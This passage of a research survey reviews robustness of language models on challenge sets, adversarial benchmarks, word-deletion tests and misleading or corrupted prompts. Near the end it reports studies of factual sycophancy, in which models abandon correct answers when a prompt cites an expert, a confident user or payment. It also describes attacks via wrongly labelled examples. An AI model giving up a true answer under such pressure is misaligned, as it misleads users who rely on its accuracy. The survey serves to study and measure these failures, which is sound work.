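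Every model tested with CheckList scored above 89% on ordinary duplicate questions, but the smallest OPT averaged only 51% on the CheckList items. Larger models in a family generally did better, until the gains levelled off. On several of the 53 tests, accuracy fell by 10 points from one size to the next, and on seven of them no model exceeded 60%. The smallest model in a family had often already passed the tests that the largest one passed.

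T5 with 3 or 11 billion parameters did clearly better than the smaller T5 models. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and TÜLU 2, fine-tuned on the same question pairs, did not improve on the largest T5. However, comparisons between T5 and the other families are less informative about size, because T5's pre-training included supervised tasks as well as text prediction.

For contrast sets, the researchers prompted models with eight worked examples instead of fine-tuning them. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 had much lower consistency than accuracy on the original items, even though its instruction tuning had included training data for nearly all the tasks. It was more consistent than the 2020 models on four datasets, including the film reviews. On BoolQ and DROP, its ordinary scores were better than those models' scores, but its consistency did not show a matching gain. Chain-of-thought prompting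 did not raise its consistency on any dataset.

TÜLU 2 was less consistent than FLAN-T5 on all but one dataset, and usually more consistent than Llama 2. The Llama 2 model in the contrast-set test was the chat version, which Meta had already tuned, so its comparison with TÜLU 2 is between two ways of tuning the same base model and can't show whether instruction tuning itself helps. The researchers tested one base model, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, with worked examples. It scored below 70% on ordinary NLI and failed most of the NLI challenge sets, but they did not run a tuned version for comparison.

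### AdvGLUE and the case for small tuned models

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) altered items from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, draws on 14 attack methods. Some change words, for example by misspelling "foolish" as "fo01ish"; others rephrase a sentence or add distracting text such as a random web link. The rest of the benchmark consists of human-written items from earlier challenge sets, including ANLI. ELECTRA, a strong model of the time, averaged 93.2% on GLUE but 41.7% on AdvGLUE.

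Automatic attacks often change an item's meaning as well as its wording. The benchmark's creators removed about 90% of the altered items because these had either changed in meaning or misled the human annotators. Gupta and colleagues found the same problem in attacks on their own models. One attack appeared to fool the largest GPT-2 94.9% of the time, but its success rate was 6% after they excluded items whose correct label had changed and items that a separate detector caught. The detector had trained on that attack, so part of the drop reflects a strong defence.

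The argument that tuning can replace size on AdvGLUE comes from *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023). They found that FLAN-T5 did about as well as much larger models, and concluded that instruction tuning benefits large language models. They measured attack success rate, which works here like an error rate, so guessing gives 50% on tasks with two labels and 66.7% on tasks with three.

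| Attack success rate (%), lower is better | AdvGLUE sentiment | AdvGLUE MNLI | AdvGLUE RTE | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters (base) | 48.7 | 73.6 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| OPT, 66 billion (base) | 47.6 | 60.3 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion (base) | 48.7 | 73.6 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| FLAN-T5, listed as 11 billion (tuned) | 40.5 | 48.8 | 56.8 | 68.6 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 46.0 | 54.6 | 35.8 | 68.8 |

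FLAN-T5 beat the large base models on sentiment and MNLI. The sentiment set has only 148 items and the MNLI set only 121, so FLAN-T5's 11.5-point lead over OPT on MNLI is less than two standard errors. It did no better than guessing on the other tasks, and it did worse than OPT on ANLI.

GPT-J and BLOOM have identical scores on all six adversarial tasks in the study, although BLOOM is 29 times as large. FLAN-T5 has the same scores as both on three of the tasks. The most likely explanation is that the models gave one label to every item in those sets, in which case the scores don't measure robustness. FLAN-T5's size is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues call it the "large" version, which in the T5 family usually means a model with under a billion parameters. Since FLAN-T5's tuning data included NLI tasks and the study didn't test the base model it was tuned from, the results offer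 little support for the claim that instruction tuning improves robustness more than size does.

### Deleting the nouns

Another way to test a model is to remove words that a reader needs and measure how accurate the model still is. For example, removing the nouns from the premise "The committee approved the budget" and the hypothesis "The committee never approved the budget" leaves "The approved the" and "The never approved the". A reader can no longer tell who approved what, but "never" still suggests a contradiction.

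In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran this test on eight recent language models and several older encoders. In other tests, they shuffled words, removed other parts of speech, or deleted the premise. Two of the eight recent models are the 7- and 32-billion-parameter base versions of OLMo 3, which were trained on the same data. The other six are tuned models from different developers.

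Raw accuracy is a poor measure on damaged items because many models fall back on one answer. Meta's Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 96% of MNLI items with the nouns removed, compared with 63% of intact items. The researchers therefore calculate centred accuracy. For each kind of damage, they average the model's score for each label over all the items, subtract that average from the label's score on each item, and take the label with the highest result as the model's answer.

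Suppose a model's average log-probabilities are −0.5 for entailment, −1.5 for neutral and −2.0 for contradiction. On one item, they are −0.6, −1.4 and −1.0, so entailment has the highest raw score. Centring subtracts the averages, which gives −0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, and the prediction becomes contradiction. This removes the model's constant preference for some labels without using the correct answers, much as the signal detection analysis of HANS separated a model's threshold from its sensitivity.

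The next step is to calculate how much of the model's performance above chance survives:

R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on intact items, s_pert is the score on damaged ones, and c is the score from guessing. R is 100 if nothing is lost and 0 if accuracy falls to chance. The larger OLMo has a centred accuracy of 90.8% on intact MNLI items and loses 17.5 points without nouns, which leaves 73.3%. With three labels, guessing gives 33.3%, so:

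R = 100 · (73.3 − 33.3) / (90.8 − 33.3) = 100 · 40.0 / 57.5 ≈ 70

On round 1 of ANLI, the same model falls from 74.0% to 42.5%, which gives R = 100 · 9.2 / 40.7 ≈ 23.

The table gives ordinary accuracy on intact items, with the ANLI figures averaged over the three rounds.

| Model | MNLI accuracy (%) | R on MNLI without nouns | ANLI accuracy (%) | R on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned on NLI) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
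| OLMo 3 7B (base) | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B (base) | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

With the nouns deleted, every system that answers directly keeps between 36% and 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, and between 14% and 29% on ANLI. Shuffling the words lowers the OLMo models' scores more than deleting the nouns does on both benchmarks. After shuffling, each OLMo model keeps 52% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 2% on ANLI.

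### What size changed in OLMo 3

The two OLMo models provide the clearest evidence on size. The larger one scores 10.2 points higher on ANLI, about eight times the standard error, but only half a point higher on MNLI. Greater size narrowed the gap between ordinary and adversarial accuracy from 37 points to 28, whereas FLAN's instruction tuning widened it when both the tuned and untuned models saw worked examples. With five worked examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo still led by about 11 points on ANLI, so a better grasp of the task does not fully explain its lead. However, both OLMo models may be near the highest possible accuracy on MNLI, which would leave little room for size to help.

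Retention hardly changed with size. On MNLI it was 68% for the smaller model and 70% for the larger, and on ANLI 14% and 19%. The ANLI difference is within the margin of error, since its standard error is about 5 points by a rough calculation.

Without examples, both OLMo 3 base models beat a RoBERTa trained on MNLI, while FLAN's much larger base model scored only 43.7% on MNLI even with examples. One possible reason is that OLMo 3's pre-training included NLI exercises. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reported instruction data in the pre-training of an earlier OLMo. If both sizes were trained on the same exercises, the comparison between them is still fair, but it may show what size adds to a model already trained on the task rather than the effect of size alone.

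### Why high retention counts against a benchmark

Deleting the nouns removes information that the answer depends on, and in earlier work people found many such items hard or impossible to label. A model that still gets most of them right must be using something other than the full meaning of the two sentences, so part of the benchmark can be solved without comparing them properly. This result does not prove that the model failed to compare the sentences when the nouns were present, because both methods lead to the same answer on an intact item.

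The model might instead recognise damaged items that it saw during pre-training. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo's public training text for MNLI and ANLI premises, and compared the items whose premises they found with the rest. Of 80 comparisons across the four open models, only seven showed a clear difference, and these went in both directions. This is evidence against memorisation but does not rule it out, because the search used the data of an earlier OLMo version and could miss paraphrased copies.

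A stronger test used 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study wrote most of the hypotheses, and 14 volunteers checked the labels. The set has 168 items in the style of MNLI, 148 that avoid MNLI's best-known cues, and 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles. Negation words appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the contradictions that avoid the cues.

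| R on new items | Without nouns, MNLI style | Without nouns, cue-free | Nouns and verbs only, MNLI style | Nouns and verbs only, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |

All eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were removed. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", the order reversed for all seven models tested. Memorisation cannot explain either result. Some of the gaps are small for sets of this size, such as 53% against 49% for DeepSeek, and the cue-free hypotheses are also longer. But the reversal is what we would expect if the models were using words like "not" and "never".

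These cues explain only part of the difference between MNLI and ANLI. With the nouns removed, the larger OLMo keeps 75% on the new MNLI-style items, 57% on the cue-free ones and 19% on ANLI. Avoiding the known cues therefore accounts for 18 points of the 56-point difference. The rest may come from other cues, such as word overlap, or from ANLI's greater difficulty, since every model scored at least 93% on the intact new items.

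ANLI also contains hints. When the researchers deleted the premise and left the hypothesis intact, GPT-4o kept 37% of its above-chance performance on ANLI and 26% on MNLI. Three of the six models with published scores for this test kept more on ANLI than on MNLI. Phrasing habits may partly explain the retained performance, as they did for the hypothesis-only RoBERTa. Factual knowledge may also contribute, because many ANLI passages come from Wikipedia and a model may know whether a hypothesis is true without reading the passage. The study also found that models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, when given no evidence.

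### The reasoning model and the missing tuned versions

Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, is the exception. It did better on intact ANLI than on intact MNLI, and with nouns removed it kept similar shares on both, 38% and 43%. Working through an item step by step may make a model depend less on surface cues, but this result covers only one model and the first 400 items of each task.

The scoring method may also explain some of the difference. Grok does not return label probabilities, so it was scored by raw accuracy, which can understate retention. DeepSeek's retention on MNLI is 49% by centred accuracy but only 22% by raw accuracy, which is lower than its centred figure for ANLI. Mistral Large 3, the other recent model scored by raw accuracy, has the next smallest gap between the two benchmarks. On the new items, Grok's results were similar to those of the other models, with retention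 of 50% on MNLI-style items and 42% on cue-free ones without nouns.

The study varies size cleanly in one family but does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Qwen3.8, a tuned model, beats the larger of the two OLMo base models by 13.6 points on ANLI with slightly fewer parameters. But Qwen's developers also used different pre-training data, so tuning may explain all of this lead or none of it. The OLMo results fill only the two base-model cells of the four-cell grid. To fill the other two, researchers would have to tune both OLMo models on the same instruction data and repeat the tests.

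## Model families tested at several sizes with and without instruction tuning

Few researchers have run adversarial tests on one model family at several sizes, both before and after tuning. Five studies come close to this design, but only one uses classic challenge sets. The others use altered mathematics problems and medical calculations, prompts whose worked examples have wrong labels, or prompts that push the model towards a false answer. Most of them use released models, so they measure the combined effect of all post-training.

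### Llama 3 on classic challenge sets

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) tested Meta's models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters before and after post-training. It compared each model's score on an adversarial test with its score on an ordinary test of the same task.

| Task | Ordinary test | Adversarial test | What makes it adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | A distracting sentence in the passage |
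| Question answering | SQuAD | Dynabench SQuAD | Questions that people wrote to fool a model |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | Altered versions of GSM8K problems |
| Paraphrase detection | QQP | PAWS | Sentences that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning |

A PAWS item might pair "The train from Leeds to York was late" with "The train from York to Leeds was late". A model that judges meaning by word overlap will get this wrong, as it will the lexical overlap items in HANS. One GSM-Plus problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two blue bolts and half as many white ones. The altered version adds a price per bolt and a discount, but the answer is still three.

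Neither the base nor the post-trained models did noticeably worse on PAWS than on QQP. Both did substantially worse on the adversarial tests for question answering and mathematics, and the pattern was similar before and after post-training.

The PAWS result differs greatly from those of the fine-tuned models that Gupta and colleagues tested, which all did badly. Size may explain some of the difference, since the largest of those models had 13 billion parameters. But fine-tuning on ordinary question pairs can also teach the word-overlap shortcut, and the Llama 3 base models had no such fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter base model also avoided the problem, so extreme size was not necessary.

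Meta's researchers plot the scores on a chart, where a model that does equally well on both tests falls on a diagonal line. A model can reach that line with two mediocre scores, so the PAWS result shows that there is no gap, but not that accuracy is high. Accuracy could also have changed even though the gaps are similar before and after post-training, because post-training could raise the ordinary and adversarial scores by the same amount. The researchers do not discuss in the text whether the gaps shrink from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

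A gap can also arise if a model has memorised the ordinary test. Meta's researchers found that 41% of GSM8K problems overlapped with text in the pre-training data, but they estimated that this raised scores by at most 1.3 points. They estimated no gain for SQuAD. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to have caused the gaps, unless the data also contained looser copies that their search missed.

### Mathematics and medical calculations

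Munjal and colleagues tested eight matched pairs of base and tuned models from five families, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They used GSM8K, Math-500 and MedCalc. MedCalc's roughly 1,000 clinical calculations test whether gains in mathematics carry over to another field, but they are not deceptive. The table gives the tuned model's score minus the base model's for the smallest and largest models in two families.

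| Effect of tuning (points) | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no examples | +5.2 | −32.7 | −1.7 | −30.7 |
| GSM8K, eight examples | +7.4 | −3.9 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Math-500 | +38.2 | +7.2 | +3.0 | −10.8 |
| MedCalc, no examples | −33.1 | −6.8 | −12.3 | −9.9 |

On the two mathematics sets, tuning helped the smaller model more, or hurt it less, in both families. FLAN's size experiment found the opposite. On MedCalc the pattern reversed, and tuning hurt the smaller models more. Munjal and colleagues conclude that the benefits of tuning depend on model size and test conditions and do not transfer reliably to a new field.

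However, their scoring method makes the comparison hard to trust. They generated 20 answers to each question and counted the question as solved if any answer was right, a measure called Pass@20. For the base models, they made each answer begin with a different one of the 20 most likely first tokens. For the tuned models, they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the answers nearly identical, so the tuned models had little more than one distinct attempt at each question while the base models had up to 20.

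The advantage can be very large. If a model solves a problem in 15% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true advantage is smaller, but it always favours the base models. Munjal and colleagues leave testing with identical sampling to future work.

Lucky guesses seem to have contributed to the MedCalc results. The smallest base model, Qwen3 0.6B, solved 93% of the diagnosis items but only 30% of the laboratory-value items. The answers to diagnosis items are scores, usually small whole numbers, which a model will often hit by chance in 20 varied attempts. The base model led on diagnosis in all eight pairs, but the tuned model led in three pairs on laboratory values, where guessing is harder.

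Some of the published figures may also be wrong. The base versions of Llama 3 3B and SmolLM 3B, two unrelated models, have identical MedCalc scores in six of seven categories. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model given one example has the same scores in all seven categories as the 8-billion-parameter base model given none. The 33-point loss for the small Llama 3 model depends on one of these suspect rows.

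The losses on GSM8K without examples probably come more from output format than from mathematics. Without examples, the tuned versions of Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 all scored between 67% and 70%, although the largest has over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. With eight examples, all four scored about 96 or 97%. The researchers required tuned models to put their reasoning and answer into a structured data format, while a separate small model extracted the base models' answers from free text. A shared problem with the required format would explain why such different models had similar scores without examples.

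Math-Perturb Hard is the closest of these tests to a challenge set. Its 279 problems look like those in Math-500, but the builders changed them so that the usual method no longer works. The tuned Llama 3 70B fell from 59.8% on Math-500 to 22.2%, and Kimi K2 from 94.2% to 76.3%. Munjal and colleagues take such drops as evidence that tuned models' gains are brittle. But they give no scores for the base models on this set, so the drops may be just as large without tuning. The altered problems may also be harder, even for a model that has memorised nothing.

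### Prompts in which every label is wrong

Researchers can also test robustness by leaving the test items unchanged and making the worked examples in the prompt misleading. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with reversed labels. In a sentiment task, positive reviews in the prompt were labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". The model then classified a new review, and the researchers scored its answer against the true label. A model that relies on what it already knows keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows the examples falls below 50%.

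Jerry Wei and colleagues tested PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, along with the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM at each size. The three PaLM models had the same training data and procedure. They used six two-label datasets, including RTE and QQP, with 100 test items per dataset and 16 examples of each label in the prompt. They left OpenAI's models out of this comparison because they could not determine which tuned model came from which base model.

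Reversing the labels in the examples barely affected small base models. Larger ones followed the reversed labels, and PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% when every label was wrong. Flan-PaLM's accuracy stayed at or above chance at every size. Increasing size therefore made base models more likely to follow examples that contradicted what they had already learned, and instruction tuning largely removed that effect.

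To see how strong the effect of the examples can be, let q be a model's accuracy with correct labels and f the probability that it reverses its usual answer. Its expected accuracy with reversed labels is

A = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f

Rearranging gives f = (q − A)/(2q − 1). OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which Jerry Wei and colleagues tested outside the matched comparison, scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with reversed ones. For this model, f = (0.903 − 0.225)/0.806 = 0.84, so it behaved as though it followed the reversed labels on 84% of the items. It was also tuned, so not every tuning recipe has the effect that Google's had on PaLM.

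Flan-PaLM could still learn from examples. When the researchers replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Since "foo" has no connection to sentiment, the model had to learn its meaning from the examples. Instruction tuning improved this kind of learning but also made the model stick to the ordinary meaning of labels that had one.

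*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so the model has to work out each symbol's meaning from the prompt. At every size, the resulting models followed reversed labels much more often than instruction-tuned ones, although their tuning data contained no reversed labels. Their accuracy against the reversed labels was still only at or slightly above chance. Flan-PaLM's failure to follow reversed labels was therefore a result of tuning on tasks with meaningful labels, not an unavoidable result of fine-tuning.

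Whether Flan-PaLM's behaviour counts as robust depends on the purpose of the examples. A model that ignores carelessly labelled examples gives better answers, but the same model fails to do what the user wants when the user is deliberately redefining the labels.

### Prompts in which some labels are wrong

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, treated wrong labels as an attack that a model should resist. They gave models four or eight example texts labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and reversed the labels on a growing share of them. Their safe radius is the largest share of wrong labels at which a model's accuracy stays above 70%, averaged over three random seeds. The table shows the matched pairs from the Qwen2.5 family with four examples in the prompt.

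| Qwen2.5 | Safe radius, base | Safe radius, tuned | Accuracy with correct labels, base (%) | Accuracy with correct labels, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.37 | 57 | 84 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.53 | 0.40 | 100 | 97 |
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100 | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning helps small models learn from examples at all, and that once models can do so, base and tuned versions tolerate nearly the same share of wrong labels. The figures support the first half of this conclusion. The smallest base model scored only 57% even when every label was right, so its safe radius had to be zero, and tuning raised its accuracy enough to make the radius positive. The second half holds only at 3 billion parameters, since at 1.5 billion the base model tolerated more wrong labels than the tuned one.

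That difference of 0.13 is small, about half a label in a prompt with four examples, and with only three seeds it could easily be noise. The safe radii of 0.53 and 0.60 are also puzzling, because the researchers state that they reversed at most half the labels. The data therefore fit equal tolerance above the threshold, but they come from one task and two sizes and cannot rule out a moderate effect of tuning in either direction.

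The claim that larger models are safer comes partly from a mathematical result. For a simplified one-layer model that learns regression tasks from examples, Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error R is bounded by

R ≤ L + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + O(1/N)

Here L is the error without an attack, ρ the strength of the attack, d the number of input dimensions, m the dimension of each attention head (a unit that relates tokens to one another) and N the number of examples. C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. For a fixed increase in error, the bound implies that the tolerable attack strength grows in proportion to √m.

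The Qwen2.5 results fit this only loosely. The attention heads have dimension 64 in the smallest model and 128 in the others, so the safe radius should rise by about 41% between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In the tuned models, it rose by 8% with four examples and 16% with eight. Zhang and colleagues attribute later differences to the number of layers. But with four examples, the tuned 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models had safe radii of 0.40 and 0.57, even though they have the same head dimension and number of layers. With eight examples, the larger model did slightly worse. The researchers call this experiment a qualitative stress test because the theory doesn't cover attacks that use wrong labels.

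Their results seem to contradict those for PaLM, where larger base models were more easily misled by wrong labels. The share of wrong labels explains part of the difference. A model that learns well from examples can still infer the right rule when fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but learns to give wrong answers when all of them are.

A model can also seem robust because it ignores the examples. The tuned 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a safe radius of 0.60 on a sentiment task, compared with 0.37 on the safety task. Its accuracy on sentiment hardly changed as the share of wrong labels grew, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it was using prior knowledge. They call this pseudo-robustness, although it may be just as useful as real robustness to a user with a few mislabelled examples.

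### Social pressure on factual questions

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) has the most detailed grid of models. It covers 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters from six families (OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2), including 23 matched pairs. The paper studies factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt favours a wrong one. The misleading statement in the prompt works much like the distracting sentence in Adversarial SQuAD, although the questions are ordinary factual ones and not a classic challenge set.

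Each prompt offered the true answer and one plausible wrong answer. The researchers kept an item only if the model preferred the true answer without pressure and had answered the question correctly at least once in 20 free-form attempts. They then added one of 13 statements to the prompt. Eight endorsed the wrong answer, for example by attributing it to an expert or to a user who was very sure of it. The other five gave social context without endorsing an answer, such as a user's claim to be a professor. The experiment produced 147,000 observations.

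The central quantity is the model's margin for the truth:

S = ln P(true answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

The truth margin, S₀, is the margin without pressure, and Sₜ is the margin after the statement. The size of the shift, ΔS = Sₜ − S₀, measures the model's sensitivity to pressure. The margins and the shift are in logits, the units of log-odds. A margin of 2 means the model gives the true answer 88% of the probability shared by the two options.

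A flip occurs when S₀ is positive and Sₜ is negative, meaning the shift towards the wrong answer is larger than the truth margin. The flip rate is the share of trials with a flip. Two models can therefore have the same flip rate for different reasons, one because it has small margins and the other because it reacts strongly to pressure.

Averaged over the models, an expert's endorsement of the wrong answer caused flips in 55% of trials, and a random person's endorsement caused them in 46%. A user's belief caused flips in 17% of trials when the user sounded very unsure and 47% when the user sounded very sure. An offer of money for the wrong answer caused flips in 33%. The five statements that endorsed nothing caused flips in less than 1% of trials, so the models were reacting to the endorsement, not just to extra text.

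For each model, De Marez and colleagues took the flip rate under the most effective statement and related it to size, tuning and family. These factors explained roughly 59% of the variation between models (95% interval: 39% to 78%). Size and its interaction with tuning accounted for about 63% of the explained variation, and the part of tuning's effect that was the same at every size accounted for about 15%.

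The tuned model was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen 3 14B. Among pairs above 7 billion parameters, tuning consistently lowered the worst flip rate (p = 0.006 in a sign test). Tuning had no consistent effect on smaller pairs, but the harm was large where it occurred. The worst flip rate rose by a median of 42 percentage points in harmed pairs and fell by a median of 9 in pairs that benefited. The model size at which tuning starts to help varies by family, and only Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 show a single change from harm to benefit.

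### Why larger base models flip about as often

Flip rates in the base models show no clear relationship with size. Their truth margins do grow with size, but a larger margin prevents a flip only if it exceeds the shift that the pressure causes. The margins below are invented to illustrate this.

| Invented example (logits) | Truth margin | Shift under pressure | Margin after pressure | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
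| Small base model | 2 | −5 | −3 | Yes |
| Large base model | 5 | −6 | −1 | Yes |
| Large tuned model | 13 | −9 | +4 | No |

The large base model ends up two logits closer to the correct answer than the small one, but both count as failures in the flip rate. The flip rate also would not reflect an improvement on an item that neither model flips.

To measure the real changes, De Marez and colleagues compared the smallest and largest models of each family on items that both knew. They split the difference in final margins into two parts:

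Sₜ(large) − Sₜ(small) = [S₀(large) − S₀(small)] + [ΔS(large) − ΔS(small)]

The first bracket is the change in truth margin. The second is positive if the larger model moves less towards the wrong answer. The table gives medians, which do not add up exactly because each row has its own median.

| Median change from smallest to largest model (logits) | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Truth margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
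| Resistance to the shift | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Margin after pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

In base models, greater sensitivity cancels some of the growth in truth margin, but the larger model still had the higher final margin in 81% of comparisons. It avoided 716 of the smaller model's flips but made 129 new ones.

Those counts show that larger base models do flip less often on the same items, so the flat flip rates need a further explanation, which may be the selection of items. Each model's flip rate covers only questions that it answered correctly without pressure. A larger model answers more questions correctly, and it may get some of the additional ones right by only a small margin, which makes them easy to flip. The smaller model's flip rate excludes those questions because the model got them wrong to begin with. De Marez and colleagues compared models within quarters of each model's own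 range of margins, which does not remove this difference in questions.

Truth margins grew 2.7 times as fast with size in instruction-tuned models as in untuned ones, and sensitivity fell with size rather than rising as it did without tuning. As a result, many more items kept a positive margin under pressure. Flip rates fell with size in every quarter of the margin range, with rank correlations of −0.70 or stronger. The larger tuned model had the higher final margin in 94% of comparisons.

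### What tuning changes at a given size

De Marez and colleagues made the same calculation for each base model and its tuned version. Across 28,704 paired observations, tuning raised the median truth margin by 10.75 logits, while the shifts under pressure grew by a median of 2.67. The flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3% on the same items.

Tuned models are not necessarily more suggestible, even though their shifts were larger. Tuning makes a model more confident in general, and the spread of truth margins was 3.9 times as wide in tuned models as in base models, so the same relative change appears as a larger shift. After dividing each shift by the spread of the model's own margins, the researchers found no reliable difference in sensitivity, but the gain in truth margin remained large, at 1.10 standard deviations. Tuning thus reduced flips mainly by making the models more confident in answers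 they already preferred.

Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were an exception. Their gain in truth margin was modest, and the tuned models were more sensitive to pressure even on the adjusted scale, which explains why tuning sometimes made them worse. When the researchers simulated flip rates after removing the differences between base and tuned models in both margins and shifts, the variation due to the interaction between size and tuning shrank by about 80% (interval 55% to 92%).

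The benefit also depended on the kind of pressure. Tuning lowered the flip rate by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief and 6.3 when the user cited other people, but only 0.7 when the user offered money. The effect was small with money because tuning caused nearly as many flips (301) as it prevented (327).

These averages are less certain than one would expect from the number of observations, because the paired data cover only 87 questions. The 7.0-point fall in the flip rate has a 95% interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points when the questions are treated as the sample. When the researchers instead treated the 23 model pairs as the sample, the average benefit was no longer reliable, since its direction varied with model size. They also cite earlier work by Hong and colleagues, who compared base and tuned models from three families in multi-turn conversations and found no clear effect of post-training.

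Some training methods aim to make tuned models less overconfident, and lower confidence means smaller truth margins. De Marez and colleagues suggest that such training could therefore make a model easier to talk out of a correct answer without changing its accuracy when it isn't under pressure, but they did not test this.

### How size and tuning interact in each grid

The five experiments disagree about whether tuning matters more in small models or in large ones.

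| Study | Adversarial input | Effect of tuning on smaller models | Effect of tuning on larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Classic challenge sets | Gaps stay similar | Gaps stay similar |
| Munjal and colleagues | New field (MedCalc) | Large losses, unreliable data | Mostly smaller losses |
| Jerry Wei and colleagues | All labels wrong | Little change, since neither version follows them | Stops the model from following them |
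| Zhang and colleagues | Some labels wrong | Makes the smallest model able to do the task | No difference at 3 billion parameters |
| De Marez and colleagues | Social pressure | Mixed, sometimes much worse | Usually fewer flips |

The results disagree partly because the small base model could do the task in some experiments but not in others. In the corrupted-label experiment, the smallest Qwen2.5 base model could not, so tuning produced an easy gain that was not possible at larger sizes. De Marez and colleagues removed this kind of gain by keeping only questions that each model already answered correctly. Tuning then looked worse for small models and better for large ones.

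The PaLM and sycophancy results are more consistent than they first appear. In both experiments, tuning made large models more likely to rely on what they had already learned when the prompt contradicted it. De Marez and colleagues count this as robustness because their selection ensures that what the model had learned is correct. In the PaLM experiment, which reversed the labels, the same tendency prevents a model from following the prompt.

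Tuned models will not necessarily do better on challenge sets, where a model often initially favors the wrong answer. A larger margin in favor of that answer would make the error harder to correct. Flan-PaLM's lower accuracy on misleading HANS items is compatible with this, although nobody has measured its margins there. The only grid that uses classic challenge sets, Llama 3's, shows no clear benefit or harm from post-training.

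## Instructions worded differently from those seen in training

Instruction tuning may reduce a model's prompt robustness by making it depend on the wording of its tuning templates, so that it does worse when a user phrases the same request differently. A model can also wrongly keep its answer when a change in wording changes the meaning of the request.

### Prompts that ask for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick tested whether models respond to changes in a prompt's meaning. They wrote more than 30 prompts for NLI. Some describe the task correctly, as in "Are we justified in saying that ...?" Misleading prompts describe a different task, such as deciding whether the text is sports news. Irrelevant prompts put an unrelated sentence between the premise and the hypothesis. The main tests used RTE and included T0, whose tuning data contained no NLI.

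Without labelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading prompts as with proper ones. The 11-billion version did worse when the prompt asked for an unrelated task, but not when it asked for a similar one, such as judging whether the hypothesis paraphrases the premise. Only T0++, the version tuned on the most datasets, did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind of prompt. But T0++ scored 78% when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the RTE sentences are grammatical, so a model that did what the prompt asked would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ also scored 72% when a remark about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction.

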